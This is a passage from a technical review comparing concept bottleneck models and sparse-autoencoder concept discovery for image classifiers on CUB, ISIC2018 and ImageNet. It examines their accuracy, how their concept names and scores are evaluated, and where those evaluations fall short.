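The next table gives accuracy in percent at NCC = 5. ISIC2018 is a set of skin lesion photographs with seven diagnoses, some much more common than others. Its column therefore shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis. The VLG-CBM results are for the version that looks for every concept in every image.

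| Model | Features from | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | network trained on the task | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM | the same | 73.7 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM | the same | 69.1 | 64.6 | too costly |
| Label-free CBM | the same | 58.1 | 64.3 | 62.2 |
| DN-CBM | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| DN-CBM | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

M-CBM leads on all three datasets. But its large lead over DN-CBM is only weak evidence that its way of naming and scoring concepts is better, because the two models use different feature extractors. On CUB, M-CBM starts from a network already trained to separate the 200 species, while DN-CBM starts from CLIP, with units learned from general web images. DN-CBM can't use the bird network because its naming step needs CLIP's text encoder. That is a real disadvantage of the method, but a comparison of how well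 the two models discover concepts would have to use the same features for both.

The comparison with VLG-CBM and the label-free CBM is fairer, because all three use the same network on each dataset. On CUB, though, much of the accuracy still comes from the bird network. When De Santis and colleagues limited the number of non-zero weights instead (NEC = 5), M-CBM reached 72.5%, while Srivastava and colleagues measured 68.9% for an untrained concept layer under the same limit. On ImageNet, M-CBM reached 71.2% and the untrained layer 41.5%. The discovered concepts therefore seem to add about 4 points on CUB and 30 on ImageNet, though the measurements come from separate papers.

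The explanations differ more visibly than the accuracies. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM's main reason was "black mask across eyes", which a birdwatcher would also look for, followed by a grey body with white underparts and white wing bars. DN-CBM misclassified the bird as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its main reasons included "colors", "kramer" and "flea". It classified a melanoma correctly, because of "magnesium" and "ted". Such names are to be expected when units that respond to close-up photographs of skin are named from a general vocabulary of single words.

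An M-CBM explanation can also be clear but wrong. In one photograph of a skin lesion, the model scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present when they were not, and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma. Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist could have found this error because the concept's name describes something she can look for, unlike a name such as "ted".

### Concept scores graded by their own labeller

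De Santis and colleagues also measured how well the concept layer detects its concepts on test images. On CUB, the average AUC was 90.0% for M-CBM and 62.0% for VLG-CBM. On the skin lesions, it was 80.6% for M-CBM and 73.4% for VLG-CBM. The worst tenth of each model's concepts on CUB averaged 79.1% for M-CBM and 45.6% for VLG-CBM, the latter no better than guessing.

GPT-4.1 labelled the test images for M-CBM and Grounding DINO labelled them for VLG-CBM, and each had also produced the training labels for the same concept model. As De Santis and colleagues point out, the AUC therefore measures how well a concept layer predicts its own labeller. If GPT-4.1 marked "long tail" on every flycatcher, whether or not the tail was in view, a concept layer that recognised flycatchers would score close to 100% despite the labelling mistakes. When given example photographs, GPT-4.1 matched CUB's human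 labels only about 70% to 74% of the time.

The choice of test images may also help M-CBM. Its labels cover only images on which the unit was very active or not active at all, apparently in the test set as well as the training set. The test would then lack borderline cases, such as a half-hidden wing bar, where a detector is most likely to fail. But it also includes inactive images that resemble the active ones, which makes it harder, so the net effect is unclear.

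In a further experiment, De Santis and colleagues showed how much depends on the labeller by replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model that accepts images and text. They kept the same SAE and features, but also changed the model that merges similar names.

| Labeller | CUB: concepts, concept AUC, class accuracy | ImageNet: concepts, concept AUC, class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 278, 90.0%, 73.7% | 2,648, 88.9%, 72.2% |
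| InternVL3.5 | 195, 74.5%, 71.4% | 1,768, 71.0%, 56.8% |

InternVL3.5 gave many of the same units similar, generic names, so they yielded fewer and vaguer concepts. Concept AUC fell by 16 to 18 points on both datasets. The features had not changed, so the 90% obtained with GPT-4.1 must depend partly on that model, not only on the discovered units.

Class accuracy fell by 15 points on ImageNet but by only 2 on CUB. De Santis and colleagues suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage, because telling its classes apart takes less information. That would fit the results with random words and untrained layers. A developer who judged the new labels by species accuracy would hardly have noticed that the concepts had become much worse.

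### Rebuilding images from phrases

*Concepts from Representations* goes back to using CLIP's text vectors, whereas M-CBM trains a new detector for each discovered concept. Its method, PCBM-ReD, also uses an SAE to find units in the image features. One model describes the 20 images that activate a unit most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases. The language model then rates each phrase from 1 to 10 for being visible, specific and relevant to the task, and only phrases rated above 6 are kept.

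A selection step adds phrases one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves how well the selected phrases' text vectors reconstruct the training images' vectors. It skips phrases that only repeat what the others already cover, because they don't improve the reconstruction.

To score a new image, PCBM-ReD writes its vector z as a weighted sum of the text vectors t₁, t₂, …, and ignores whatever remains:

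ẑ = ĉ₁t₁ + ĉ₂t₂ + …

The coefficient ĉⱼ is the concept score. A linear classifier with weights W on the rebuilt vector then has the class totals

Wẑ = ĉ₁(Wt₁) + ĉ₂(Wt₂) + …

so the weight of phrase j for each class is an entry of Wtⱼ, and the model has the form of a CBM.

With a large version of CLIP, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear probe and 85.7% for LaBo. The main text describes the decomposition as sparse, with a few key concepts for each image, but in the appendix the search for the number of phrases per image starts at 650. The vectors in this version of CLIP have 768 numbers, so any 768 independent phrases, even random words, would rebuild every image's vector exactly, and 650 can come very close. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet without further training was 72.90% with the original vectors and 72.89% with the rebuilt ones. High accuracy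 is therefore expected whatever the phrases are, and can't show that they are right.

The choice of phrases matters more when there are few of them. Accuracy on three datasets levelled off at about 300 phrases. With smaller sets, phrases from the SAE did better than phrases that a language model wrote without seeing the images. Phrases found in a different image encoder did worse than phrases found in the model's own encoder. These results are modest evidence that discovering concepts in the features produces concepts better suited to them.

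A coefficient is also harder to interpret than a CLIP score, because it depends on the other phrases. Suppose two phrases with similar meanings, "yellow petals" and "bright yellow flower", have vectors (1, 0) and (0.90, 0.44), and an image of a yellow flower has vector (0.80, 0.60). The image has a high cosine similarity to both phrases, 0.80 and 0.98. But rebuilding it from their vectors requires taking about 1.36 times the second and subtracting about 0.43 times the first, so "yellow petals" gets a negative coefficient even though the flower is yellow. The selection step removes exact repetition, but linearly independent phrases can still overlap this much.

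Thirty-nine volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations as more visual and more faithful to the image than LaBo's overall, although LaBo did better on food. The volunteers saw only images that the models had classified correctly, and a phrase that describes the class in general will usually fit such images. Some concepts in the printed examples don't fit, such as "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which is among the top three for a Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog.

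*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) finds concepts without SAEs. It uses segmentation or detection models to cut training images into regions, turns each region into a vector, and groups similar vectors. Each concept is a group of similar-looking crops, such as many images of the same kind of wing. Users can look at the crops instead of relying on a name, so the method suits details that are hard to put into words. The crops show what went into a concept, but they don't guarantee that its score on a whole photograph depends on the matching region.

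### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

A user may also want to know whether a particular concept is among those discovered. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this for an SAE with 65,536 units, trained on features of ImageNet images from a later layer of CLIP. They named each unit after the best-fitting concept on a list, then counted how many of the listed concepts had at least one unit.

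| Concept list | Concepts with a unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of colours, textures, parts and objects | 1,153 of 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM's list for ImageNet | 3,445 of 4,729 | 72.8% |
| 3,000 common English words | 1,857 of 3,000 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER, another list for ImageNet | 4,333 of 7,827 | 55.3% |
| 20,000 common English words | 5,596 of 20,000 | 28.0% |

The dictionary was trained on ImageNet and has more than eight times as many units as the longer ImageNet list has concepts. Yet 27% to 45% of the concepts on the two ImageNet lists had no matching unit.

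These shares are rough estimates. Each unit gets exactly one name, so if a list contains both "a long tail" and "long tails", one phrase may get all the matching units and the other will be counted as missing. Many of the 20,000 common words also describe nothing visible. On the other hand, every unit is counted towards its best match, even a poor one, which inflates the shares. The matching also relies on CLIP scores, which have weaknesses of their own.

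A second test of the names uses LLaVA, which receives its images through the same CLIP encoder. Kulkarni and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white picture, set one unit to a high value, and prompted it to describe the picture in one word. The answers matched the names for the units "bread" and "bathroom", but the unit named "race" produced "truth" and the one named "white wing tips" produced "hair". A matching answer is good evidence for a name, because LLaVA is never given the name. A different answer is harder to interpret, since a unit can respond to the right thing and still have little influence on LLaVA.

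Only 18.8% of units scored above average both on this test and on the fit between their name and the images that activate them. If the two scores were unrelated, the share would be about 17%, given how many units were above average on each. The scores are therefore almost unrelated, and a name that fits a unit's images well is a poor guide to what the unit does inside another model. The abstract describes the 18.8% as a sign that most units are of little use, but "above average" is a relative standard. With a lower cut-off, taken from CLIP's own features, the share rose to 29.1%.

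Kulkarni and colleagues combined discovery with a specified list to give users concepts that were missing. They kept the 30,000 units with the highest scores and added about 2,000 for concepts on VLG-CBM's list that those units did not cover. The new units' names had a higher average score for fit than those of the kept units, 0.323 against 0.238, but the new units were less effective at steering LLaVA.

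The new units were trained with CLIP scores for the concepts' names as labels, and how well the names fit was then measured with a larger version of CLIP. No person checked whether the units detect their concepts. The design lets people choose concepts for the list again, but the model may not be able to detect the ones they add, which is the problem that discovering concepts in the features was meant to avoid.

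### When to let the features choose

A missing unit does not mean that the features lack the concept. The SAE loss shows why. Suppose that a curved bill moves the feature vector by a distance s in some direction, and that no other unit covers this direction. Giving the concept a unit with activation h changes its part of the loss from s² to

(s − h)² + λh

which is smallest at h = s − λ/2. If s is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero. With λ = 0.1, a concept that moves the vector by 0.04 gets no unit, because the penalty for activating one outweighs the better reconstruction. A trained probe could still detect the curved bill perfectly if little else varied in that direction. SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active units, like the one Kulkarni and colleagues used, tend to leave out weak concepts for the same reason.

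Small details are therefore the most likely to be missing, and they often matter for classifying birds and skin lesions. A larger dictionary or training images from the right field can help capture them. The SAE trained on CC3M had no units for parts of birds, while the one trained on bird photographs for M-CBM led to the concept "black mask across eyes". But the developer can only adjust the training and check which concepts result.

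Discovering concepts in the features suits a developer who wants to examine a finished classifier. She has not committed to a list of concepts, and she may need to find a pattern that nobody expected, such as a response to the ruler in a photograph of a mole. For her, the images that activate a unit are more reliable than the unit's name, which she can treat as a caption that someone wrote after looking at a few of those images.

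One of M-CBM's concepts for skin lesions, "blue-white veil", is also on the dermatologist's list, and it contributed to the model's diagnosis of a melanoma. This suggests that the lesion classifier had learned something related to the veil without being trained on labels for it. But GPT-4.1 supplied both the concept's name and its labels, and no dermatologist checked either. If the dermatologist labels images with and without the veil herself, she can test the concept's score in the same way as any other. She can also train a probe on her own labels for any criterion that the SAE did not find.
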